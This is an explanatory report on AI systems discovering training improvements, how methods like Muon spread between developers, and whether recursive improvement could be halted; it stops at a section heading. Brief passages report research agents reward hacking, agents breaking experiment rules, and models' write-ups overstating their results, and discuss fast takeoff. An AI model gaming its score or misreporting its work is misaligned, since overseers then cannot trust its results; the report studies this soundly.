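# How AI-discovered algorithmic improvements spread beyond their developer, and who could halt them

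## What counts as an algorithmic improvement, and what does it mean for one to spread?

An algorithmic improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change in method that gives more capability for the same computation. More chips also give more capability, but the buyer pays for them every time, whereas a better method can cost a great deal to find and very little to copy. People used to find all such methods, but AI systems now find some of them. This raises the practical question of how far and how fast a method spreads once one company's AI has found it, and the political question of whether any company or government could stop the improvement across the whole field if it wanted to.

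Most of the discussion concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the weights. The program makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and a rule called the optimizer uses that error to change the weights slightly. A large training run repeats this over trillions of words. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage on huge amounts of text, and it produces a model that can continue a document but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training further trains the model to follow instructions or to work through a problem before it answers. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user sends it a question.

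Each of these stages has its own improvements. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists dozens. The best-known pretraining improvement is the transformer, which compares all the words in a text with each other at once, whereas older networks read them one after another. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The research group Epoch AI analysed 231 language models and estimated that the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of the field's ordinary progress. A post-training example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. An inference example is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next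 few words and the large model only checks them.

The term "algorithmic improvement" is slightly misleading because it also covers better selection and cleaning of training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains.

### Effective compute

Researchers use "effective compute" to mean the physical computation a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a company trains a model with 10^25 arithmetic operations, using methods twice as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 2 × 10^25, the number of operations last year's methods would have needed to produce the same model.

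Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)), or eightfold over two years, so a run that took 10,000 chips would take 1,250 two years later. People often round 2.8 up to 3, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does in calculating that a run needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. The true rate is disputed, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Physical computation for the leading models has also been growing, by roughly five times a year according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The two gains multiply, so effective compute has been growing more than tenfold a year.

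A single multiplier is a simplification, though, because some methods help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads in sequence. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So a developer with more chips can gain more from the same method.

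### What makes a method easy to pass on

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight" for much the same thing: a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes chips, raw datasets, trained models and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into something proprietary. Excluding public knowledge makes sense in a study of how to keep secrets, but it makes the definition too narrow for studying spread, because a publicly known method still improves the models of developers who adopt it later.

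The RAND team sets out six properties that affect how an insight leaks and what it is worth to whoever gets it. One is size. A prompting trick can be passed on in a couple of sentences of conversation, whereas a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. Another is access, meaning the number of people who need the method to do their jobs, which can include many engineers if the method is in daily use. A third is the medium in which the insight is held. The same training recipe (the full set of choices needed to train a model) may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so a thief can go after whichever is easiest.

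Observability is how much an outsider can work out from the product. Once OpenAI had released models that reason at length before answering, competitors could see that this was possible and roughly what it looked like. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no trace in the outputs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat transferability and shelf life as affecting how valuable an insight is more than how secure it is. A transferable method works on other model families, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it remains valuable to be the only developer with the method. It may last weeks or years, and can end because something better comes along or because another developer finds the same method independently.

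A method's value does not appear to correlate strongly with how much information it takes to describe. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that the transformer's attention mechanism, one of the field's most valuable ideas, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's five security levels for insights therefore focus on limiting who knows what.

An algorithmic improvement has spread, in the strict sense, when another developer can use it to train or run a better model. A developer may know that a rival has a method, or even have a description of it, and still be unable to make it work. Capabilities can also spread without the method behind them. Anyone can download a model with open weights, though usually without the training data or full recipe. Distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) passes on some of the stronger model's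 capabilities without revealing how it was built. Two developers can also discover the same method independently, which from the outside may look just like a leak.

### Why a method differs from a weight file

Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights can run the model that day, or train it a little further for some purpose, without doing any research. But they have only that one model, which will become outdated, whereas a method can be applied to each new model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and use RLHF to illustrate it. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had nothing to run, but could have made every language model they trained from then on more usable.

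But only a recipient with enough compute, data and engineering skill can do this. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the computation for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek noted that this figure left out the earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A follower with a good recipe can skip much of the research but still needs the cluster and people who can keep a training run going on it.

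The distinction isn't absolute, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and a recipient who can't use a method can still sell it to someone who can. The difference is sharpest when a company wants to take something back. It can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and delete them if it must, but it can't make people forget an idea they have understood.

### Three places where AI can improve AI

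AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the word "self" often causes confusion. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" is purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more exact. It says that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement, and that this can happen through a system of people, AI agents and computers, with no AI rewriting itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts the work partly by how far each system closes the loop. For anyone who wants to stop the process, where the loop runs matters more than how far it is closed.

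A single system can find and reuse its own improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent (a language model plus a program that directs its work) that edits its own program. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), the system picks an earlier version of itself from an archive and changes the code, and a test determines whether the new version joins the archive. In HyperAgents, the component that makes the changes can also change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that, on the task of designing rewards for a four-legged robot, HyperAgents scored 0.372, against 0.213 when that component stayed fixed. Each score comes from five runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Whoever runs a system like this can switch it off.

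The loop can also run inside a company, whose staff use the current model to help build its replacement. *When AI builds itself* describes this process for Anthropic's own model, Claude. Until 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. In the final stage, agents would design and train their successors with no human doing the work. Even then, management could in principle stop the process, because the company controls the chips, the code and the weights.

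The loop can also run between companies. Suppose one developer's AI finds a better optimizer and the developer publishes it. A rival trains its next model with that optimizer, and the stronger model finds a way to reduce the memory needed for long documents. The first developer reads the rival's code and adopts the method. Each company's AI has now improved the other's, though neither has modified its own code. Methods can also spread without publication when an engineer changes jobs.

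### Hanson, Drexler and the missing off switch

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated how an AI takeoff would go. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", according to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, in which one AI would improve itself over weeks or hours and leave everything else behind. He thought the increase would be local because AI systems differ too much internally to share what they have learned. Two AIs that both see an apple would, in effect, think about it in different languages. Hanson (2008), in *Shared AI Wins*, replied that this was true of systems built by academic visionaries but much less true of commercial software, where developers converge on standards and loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that pool their improvements.

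A day later, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". If AI systems mostly improve by accumulating shared content, the whole sector might grow very quickly while no single project gets far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need many powerful, closely spaced insights of its own. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective (2^20), but Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough.

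The record since then fits neither side neatly. Hanson doubted that there were many deep insights about architecture to be had. Yet in the estimates that Epoch AI discusses, which rest on heavy extrapolation from small experiments, most of the efficiency gain came from just two changes: the transformer, and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a fixed budget between model size and data. That looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. But researchers published both, and developers everywhere took them up, which is Hanson's picture. (Yudkowsky's apple, besides, was about learned content, the sort of thing that sits in weights. An optimizer can move between models that share no concepts at all.)

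The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up human tasks of every kind, including those of AI research. The resulting improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". The argument doesn't depend on an AI that rewrites itself, which would be harder to build, because developers incorporate the advances themselves. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same title, Drexler expected developers to "pounce on" each advance and build it into more and more services.

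Critics of Drexler's report have mostly objected to a different part, the forecast that advanced AI would take the form of many specialised services. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes Rohin Shah's objection that one general agent would outperform such a collection at most tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* adds that Drexler neglected foundation models, single large models that serve many purposes. Both objections look sound about products, but they don't undermine the point about research, since results can pass between a few developers of general models as well as between hundreds of makers of narrow ones. There would be fewer participants, though, because few organisations can afford to train a large general model.

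Even with few participants, no single developer can halt the loop between companies by stopping its own work. Its published methods stay in use, and its rivals' models go on finding new ones. A halt would have to reach every developer with the compute, data and skill to carry on. This didn't much trouble Hanson or Drexler. Hanson counted leaks and shared sources as a protection, because they limit how far one developer can pull ahead of the rest. Drexler thought that basic AI technology could improve itself quickly without harm as long as people managed the applications carefully. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs, taken together, won't race ahead of humans.

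## What improvements to AI training have AI systems found so far?

In 2023, researchers at Google used an automated search over programs to find a better optimizer, which they named Lion. The search started from an existing update rule, made random changes to it, trained small models with each variant and kept the variants that did best. It used no language model. Lion is simpler than AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, one of recent error signals and one of their size. Lion stores only one, which saves memory, and it uses only the sign of the update it computes, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

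Lion is still a standard example of a machine-discovered optimizer, and *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) cites it as one, but it hasn't replaced AdamW. Lu and colleagues test their system on nine training tasks, all of which start from AdamW, its predecessor Adam or the older SGD. Their list of established optimizers that an agent might build on includes Muon, a newer design by people, but not Lion.

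### How the search works

Language models have since taken over proposing changes. This makes the search far more efficient, because a random edit usually breaks a program, while a language model mostly suggests edits that at least make sense. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). Its predecessor needed millions of samples from a language model to improve 10 or 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can rework hundreds of lines.

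A person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change and writes a function that scores the result. After that the loop runs by itself:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with an edit, giving the lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
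4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, on a small, cheap test first and on harder ones only if the early results look good.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

In one illustration, the system has to improve a program that trains a network to classify images. The model generates a revision with six blocks of layers instead of three and the AdamW optimizer instead of Adam. A graduate student might have suggested the same changes, but the system can try thousands of such revisions and measure each one.

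Simpler versions have no database and keep only the best program so far. AlphaEvolve also keeps lower-scoring programs that work differently, since one of them may later be a better starting point.

The loop only works where a computer can score the answers, which rules out questions that need a person to judge them. Scoring also has to take fairly little compute. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours testing one idea, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model. So the search has to work on small models or single components, and a change that helps there may not help a large model.

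The score is also the only thing the search improves. If there is a way to raise it without doing the task properly, an agent may well find it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a reward hacking rate of 39% for a human-engineered agent on a family of research tasks.

### What Google gained from AlphaEvolve

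AlphaEvolve is also the best-documented case of an AI system improving the training of a frontier model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) reports that the agent sped up one kernel in Gemini, Google's family of models, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (A kernel is a small, low-level program that performs one operation on the chip, in this case a large matrix multiplication.) The agent also made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the transformer's attention step, up to 32.5% faster. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity and had been in use for more than a year when the paper came out. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

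With a 23% speedup, the kernel takes about 19% less time to run. If that shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the run's original time. Most improvements to single components have a much smaller effect on the whole run, so a large percentage means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

A 1% saving is also small compared with the field's usual pace. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a 1% saving equals about three and a half days of progress. At Google's scale, it still saves a lot of money. The agent also reduced the time engineers spend on such a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. This may matter more in the long run than the 1%, because it makes it worthwhile to optimize things that nobody had time for before.

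AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by finding a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces that suit the chip. The resulting model is the same kind of model but costs slightly less to produce. AlphaEvolve got more attention for a separate result that was not the source of this speedup: a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

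A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing chips. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That is far more than the 1% gain for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years on Gemini's code and Klarna's model had more room for improvement. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1% has grown.

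### Autoresearch and the speedruns

Most of the other public evidence comes from much smaller models, where anyone with a few chips can repeat the experiment. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and now an independent researcher, had a coding agent try to improve the training of a small language model for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the system, called autoresearch, in which the agent can edit one file to improve one score, and each experiment has a fixed time limit. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping, a success rate of roughly 3%.

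Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which cut training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is encouraging because the changes could easily have helped only the model the agent found them on. But the larger model was still small, and the entire training program was 630 lines long. Karpathy expected every frontier laboratory to do the same with swarms of agents, and called the extra complexity "just engineering".

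Critics replied that this was little more than AutoML, a family of automatic tuning methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. Karpathy answered that those older methods were far weaker than a language model that can write arbitrary code, look things up and learn from earlier experiments.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides a decent test of who was right. It used Karpathy's set-up and gave each of seven methods up to 100 experiments on each of nine goals, such as a smaller model or a shorter training time. A conventional tuner that could only adjust a preset list of settings came last. It cut training time from the starting program's 600 seconds to 510, while a plain loop in which Claude Opus 5 tried one change after another cut it to 210. The critics were right that the loop is old, but a single step can now alter more than it used to.

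The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that allows AI systems to be compared with people. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, until its error on unseen text falls to a fixed target. The fastest time wins. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

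The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, each jointly with a person. One agent improved how work is divided among the chips, one merged several operations into a single kernel, and one improved a kernel's use of memory. The fourth, called Station, adjusted the training schedule. It also found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

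These are real gains, though none of them is a deep idea. That supports few conclusions, because four records is a tiny sample and most human records from the same months look similar. Nobody has published how many other attempts failed, how much computing the attempts used or how much the human partners steered the agents. The relevant ideas may have been in the agents' training data. Pretraining a model this small is also only one part of AI research, and a trick that saves two seconds here may be useless for a model a thousand times the size.

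By one reasonable sorting of the records, most of the speedup people achieved in the contest also came from borrowed methods. Methods taken straight from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted methods another 3 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total of 31. But people also invented Muon along the way, and no agent has contributed anything comparable.

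### What happens when the ideas have to be new

In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect tried a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 steps of the best human entry.

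The winning recipe relied heavily on other people's work. One main ingredient was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had posted publicly. The agent found Contra-Muon only because staff restarted the agent after it had stopped working, and it then downloaded the latest submissions. Staff stepped in about 100 times over the whole experiment, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck on one method.

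Prime Intellect also ran a round in which every idea had to pass a novelty check before the agents could test it. The agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The same agents had set a new record in each of the other rounds.

One possible explanation was that the agents paid too much attention to what people had posted. So in August, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and made 153 runs with 18 models for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. By then the human record was 2,600 steps, down from a starting point of 3,290. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 in just under nine days, about four-fifths of the way to the human record. The stronger models did better mainly because they experimented more carefully. For example, they repeated borderline results and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. But no run produced a fundamentally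 new method. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or a product of the speedrun, which rewards many small improvements.

Epoch AI tested this more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). They chose a recent training method invented by people, self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They asked models that had never seen the paper introducing the method to come up with something that works as well. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in chip time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't match it.

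This is a hard test. Few human researchers could match a successful paper on demand within days either, and a single target method is thin evidence. But a different kind of test had a similar result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished conference paper, and that paper's own authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but in both cases the authors rejected the agents' paper, citing among other things their poor judgement of what is worth publishing.

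AI systems seem to be weak at choosing which direction to pursue. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that post-train language models and found that they reliably improve the details of a plan but rarely switch to a different plan. The search loop probably encourages this, because a new approach usually starts out worse than a well-tuned old one, and a loop that keeps only immediate gains will discard it.

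### Stronger results from late 2026

The largest speedups so far come from *A-Train* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It lets a coding agent rewrite everything involved in fine-tuning a small model, from memory management to the training objective. The resulting programs reached the same quality as a well-tuned standard program 3.77 to 14.10 times as fast. In the best case, training took 229 seconds instead of 3,224.

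Most of that 14-fold gain isn't new, however. Torchtitan, an existing program built for serious training, did the same job in 803 seconds, so the agent's program was only about 3.5 times as fast as good current practice. The models were also small, with at most about two billion weights, and the programs didn't always work well on other chips or networks. One ran out of memory on a chip that had less memory, and another ran at about a third of the normal speed on an unfamiliar type of network.

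But the agent did come up with some methods that Chen, Fan and their co-authors consider new, including one that reduces rounding error. To save time, recent chips can store numbers in just four bits, with one shared scale for every 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If one token has a value of 100 and the other fifteen have values near 1, a scale wide enough for 100 is so coarse that the fifteen small values round to zero. The calculation adds up contributions from all the tokens, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so the agent sorted the tokens by size first. Values of similar size then shared a scale, and the rounding error in this step fell from 25% to 9.3%.

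This idea is small but real, and the search that produced it cost only $115 in model fees and took 13.8 hours of testing on a consumer graphics card. It also spreads easily, since an engineer who hears it described can write the code. The tuned settings that make up most of the other results are less useful to a rival, because they fit one particular model and would need tuning again for the next.

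Agents have also found improvements to other stages of training:

- *Data.* *AutoData* (2026) had an agent search for better rules for choosing pretraining text. After a few hundred steps on a small model it had rules that beat the human-designed ones, and they went on working on several sizes of model. If better data really accounts for most of the field's efficiency gains, as Epoch AI suggests, this may be a more important target than optimizers.
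- *Reinforcement learning.* Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, tested 63 variants of GRPO, a common method for training models to reason. The best one raised a small model's average score on mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5.
- *Infrastructure.* *InfraRSI* (2026) applied the loop to the settings and code for training models of 9 to 35 billion weights, spread over as many as 16 chips. That is much closer to commercial practice than a speedrun.

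The reinforcement learning result is probably weaker than it looks. Xia and colleagues chose the best of 63 tries by its score on the same tests that they report, so the reported score somewhat overstates how good it is. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 43.3% on a 2025 competition, comes to five extra problems out of 30.

Lu and colleagues ran into a related problem with their optimizer agents, which rewrite a model's optimizer while the model trains. A second agent refines the optimizer agents' instructions from one run to the next. With Claude Opus 5.5, the refined instructions raised the average score on the three practice tasks but lowered it on the six tasks that the search hadn't used, because they had partly adapted to the practice tasks.

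The *Auto-Research Arena* experiments come closest to showing that many small discoveries can add up. The agents made 32 discoveries across nine research goals. Many resemble ideas that researchers were already working on. For example, agents looking for smaller models arrived at the looped transformer, which reuses the same layers several times. The team then gave all 32 discoveries to a new search and trained the resulting model for an hour, six times as long as in the original experiments. Its training error was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the reference model with the same amount of computation. So at least some of the discoveries worked together and still helped in a longer run.

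A few research agents have been used to improve themselves. Srikanth and colleagues let one rewrite its own code for eight days, and it found seven successive improvements, including a better way to search and a better way to manage its memory. The rate of reward hacking also fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had asked for that. It is unclear whether such a process can keep going. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey, points out that a string of gains doesn't show that the system has become better at finding gains, because it may just be using up the easy ones.

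The public evidence suggests that AI systems mostly tune and recombine existing methods. Their inventions are small in scope, such as a better kernel or a neat way to round numbers. None published so far is on the scale of the transformer, or even of Muon, but that is not a reason to dismiss the results.

 The speedrun suggests that borrowing and tuning account for most of what people achieve as well.

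### What the companies don't publish

All of this leaves out frontier developers, who do most of the work. They have stronger models, more chips and more experiments to learn from than any outside group, and good commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. They publish mostly about how much work AI does, and much less about what it has found.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The word "led" needs explaining, and Campbell (2026) put the verb in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

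*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of its internal work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL4, the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No category reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

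So the estimate depends on Claude's ratings of Claude, and it measures work rather than discoveries. If a researcher has an idea and Claude runs a hundred experiments to test it, Claude may well have led most of the tasks. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to dismiss, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

OpenAI's disclosures have the same gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one of the company's models post-trained another from a fairly vague prompt. That is impressive engineering, but it doesn't show whether the model used a new method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks measures such as agent use, lines of code changed and the number of experiments.

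METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has provided the nearest thing to an outside view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If that is right, the improvements inside the company must add up to far more than the published examples suggest, even if each of them is small. The report doesn't establish what those improvements are, and Anthropic redacted part of it. The clearest public figure for the effect of a specific AI-found method on a frontier training run is still Google's 1%, from May 2025.

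## How do methods spread through papers, code and open weights?

Outsiders can't trace where AlphaEvolve's improvements went after they entered Gemini's training. The spread of Muon, an optimizer that people invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, is much easier to follow because several of the companies that adopted it have published what they changed. Muon went from a social media post to use in training a trillion-weight model in nine months.

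### How Muon works

Most of a language model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. At every training step, the computer calculates a second table of the same shape, the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Muon processes the gradient table as a whole, whereas AdamW processes each number in it separately.

It starts by adding the new gradient to a fading sum of the earlier ones, called the momentum, which smooths out noise. In practice the old sum usually keeps 95% of its size at each step, but 50% makes the arithmetic easier:

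```
0.5 × | 6  4 |  +  | 2  2 |  =  | 5  4 |
      | 4  6 |     | 2  2 |     | 4  5 |
```

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength (its singular value). This one has two, with strengths 9 and 1:

```
| 5  4 |  =  9 × | 0.5  0.5 |  +  1 × |  0.5  -0.5 |
| 4  5 |         | 0.5  0.5 |         | -0.5   0.5 |
```

A plain update would move the weights nine times as far along the first pattern as along the second. Muon orthogonalizes the matrix, which keeps the patterns but sets every strength to 1. Here the result has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Muon then subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from the weights.

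Finding the patterns exactly is slow on AI chips, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides the matrix by its overall size (here 9.06, the square root of the sum of the squared entries), so that no strength is above 1. Then it replaces the matrix X five times with

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X,

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped, and a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. This leaves the patterns alone and turns each strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. In the example, the two strengths change like this:

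| Round | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The strengths never settle at 1, because Muon's inventors chose coefficients that raise small values quickly rather than coefficients that converge exactly. Strengths between about 0.7 and 1.3 turned out to be good enough.

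Why this helps is less clear. In real training, a few patterns dominate almost every update. Keller Jordan, who runs the speedrun and led the work on Muon, speculates that the rare patterns matter more for learning than their size suggests.

### From a contest to a trillion weights

Most of the ideas behind Muon were already public. Without momentum, Muon is a simplified version of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, and a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had recommended Newton–Schulz iteration for that simplified version. In 2022 another team had published an optimizer that orthogonalized gradients, but they reported that a well-tuned older method beat it, and the idea did not spread.

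Jordan posted the new rule on X on 4 October 2024, and on 15 October used it to train the speedrun's model 35% faster than the previous record. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released the code publicly as *Muon optimizer*, which they say improves sample efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of text) by more than 30% while adding less than 3% extra time. The code applies Muon only to the matrices inside the network and uses AdamW for the other parameters.

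The speedrun contest probably mattered as much to Muon's spread as the algorithm itself. Researchers had published dozens of optimizers that they claimed beat AdamW, but they had often tuned AdamW badly for the comparison, and companies had learned to ignore them. In the speedrun, anyone who could tune AdamW well enough to beat Muon could have set a record by switching back to it. Seven different people set the next twelve records, and all of them kept Muon.

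Jordan didn't know whether Muon would work for much larger models. On 24 February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, largely answered this question in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that Muon needed two additions. One was weight decay, an old technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step so that they don't grow without limit.

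The other was a correction for the size of each matrix. After orthogonalization, the typical entry of an n × m matrix is 1/√max(n, m), so a matrix 4,096 wide gets changes of about 1/64 per weight, while a small one gets much larger changes. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(n, m), which cancels the effect of size and makes a typical change about as large as one from AdamW. PyTorch, the standard software library for training neural networks, now includes Muon and lets developers choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. With Moonshot's, they can reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW, so switching takes much less tuning.

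Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. They released their code and Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, along with copies of the model saved partway through training.

At a larger scale, attention scores became a new problem. These scores set how much one token should draw on another. Many "heads" compute them in parallel, each multiplying a "query" for one token by a "key" for the other. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its trillion-weight model of July 2025, the scores soon passed 1,000 in a test run with 53 billion weights. Scores that high can make the training error jump or ruin the run. They had been less common with AdamW.

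Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each head after every update. If the score exceeds 100, the program shrinks that head's query and key matrices to bring it back down. For example, if the score is 400, the program halves both matrices, which cuts the score to 100. Moonshot called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip, and used it to train the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. The clipping was mostly needed early on, and after about 30% of the run the scores had fallen to a normal range by themselves.

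The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model, solved what may be the same problem differently. *GLM-5* (2026), its February report with Tsinghua University, describes a conflict between Muon and latent attention, a memory-saving design that DeepSeek had published. With Muon, a test model using latent attention scored 33.5 on a programming benchmark, against 38.5 for a model with an older type of attention. Zhipu split the attention matrices into one piece per head and orthogonalized each piece separately. This "Muon Split" raised the benchmark score to 36.7, and the attention scores stayed stable without clipping.

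In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion weights and an optimizer called Per-Head Muon, which also treats each attention head separately. Moonshot may have borrowed the idea from Zhipu or come up with it on its own. One of Muon's first contributors had already shown in 2024 that Muon worked better when the query and key matrices were handled separately rather than joined together, so splitting by head was a fairly small next step.

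DeepSeek also switched to Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the optimizer made training faster and more stable for a model with 1.6 trillion weights. To train the model with Muon, the company had to write a new way of dividing the optimizer's work among chips.

By mid-2026 the published training recipes looked very similar. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compares leading open mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. These models use Muon for the weight matrices, a weight decay of around 0.1 and a learning rate that ends at about a tenth of its peak. *On MUON optimization* (2026) finds Muon and its variants "significantly overrepresented" among the most capable models whose optimizer is public. This excludes most of the American frontier models, whose developers don't disclose the optimizer.

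### How much Muon saves

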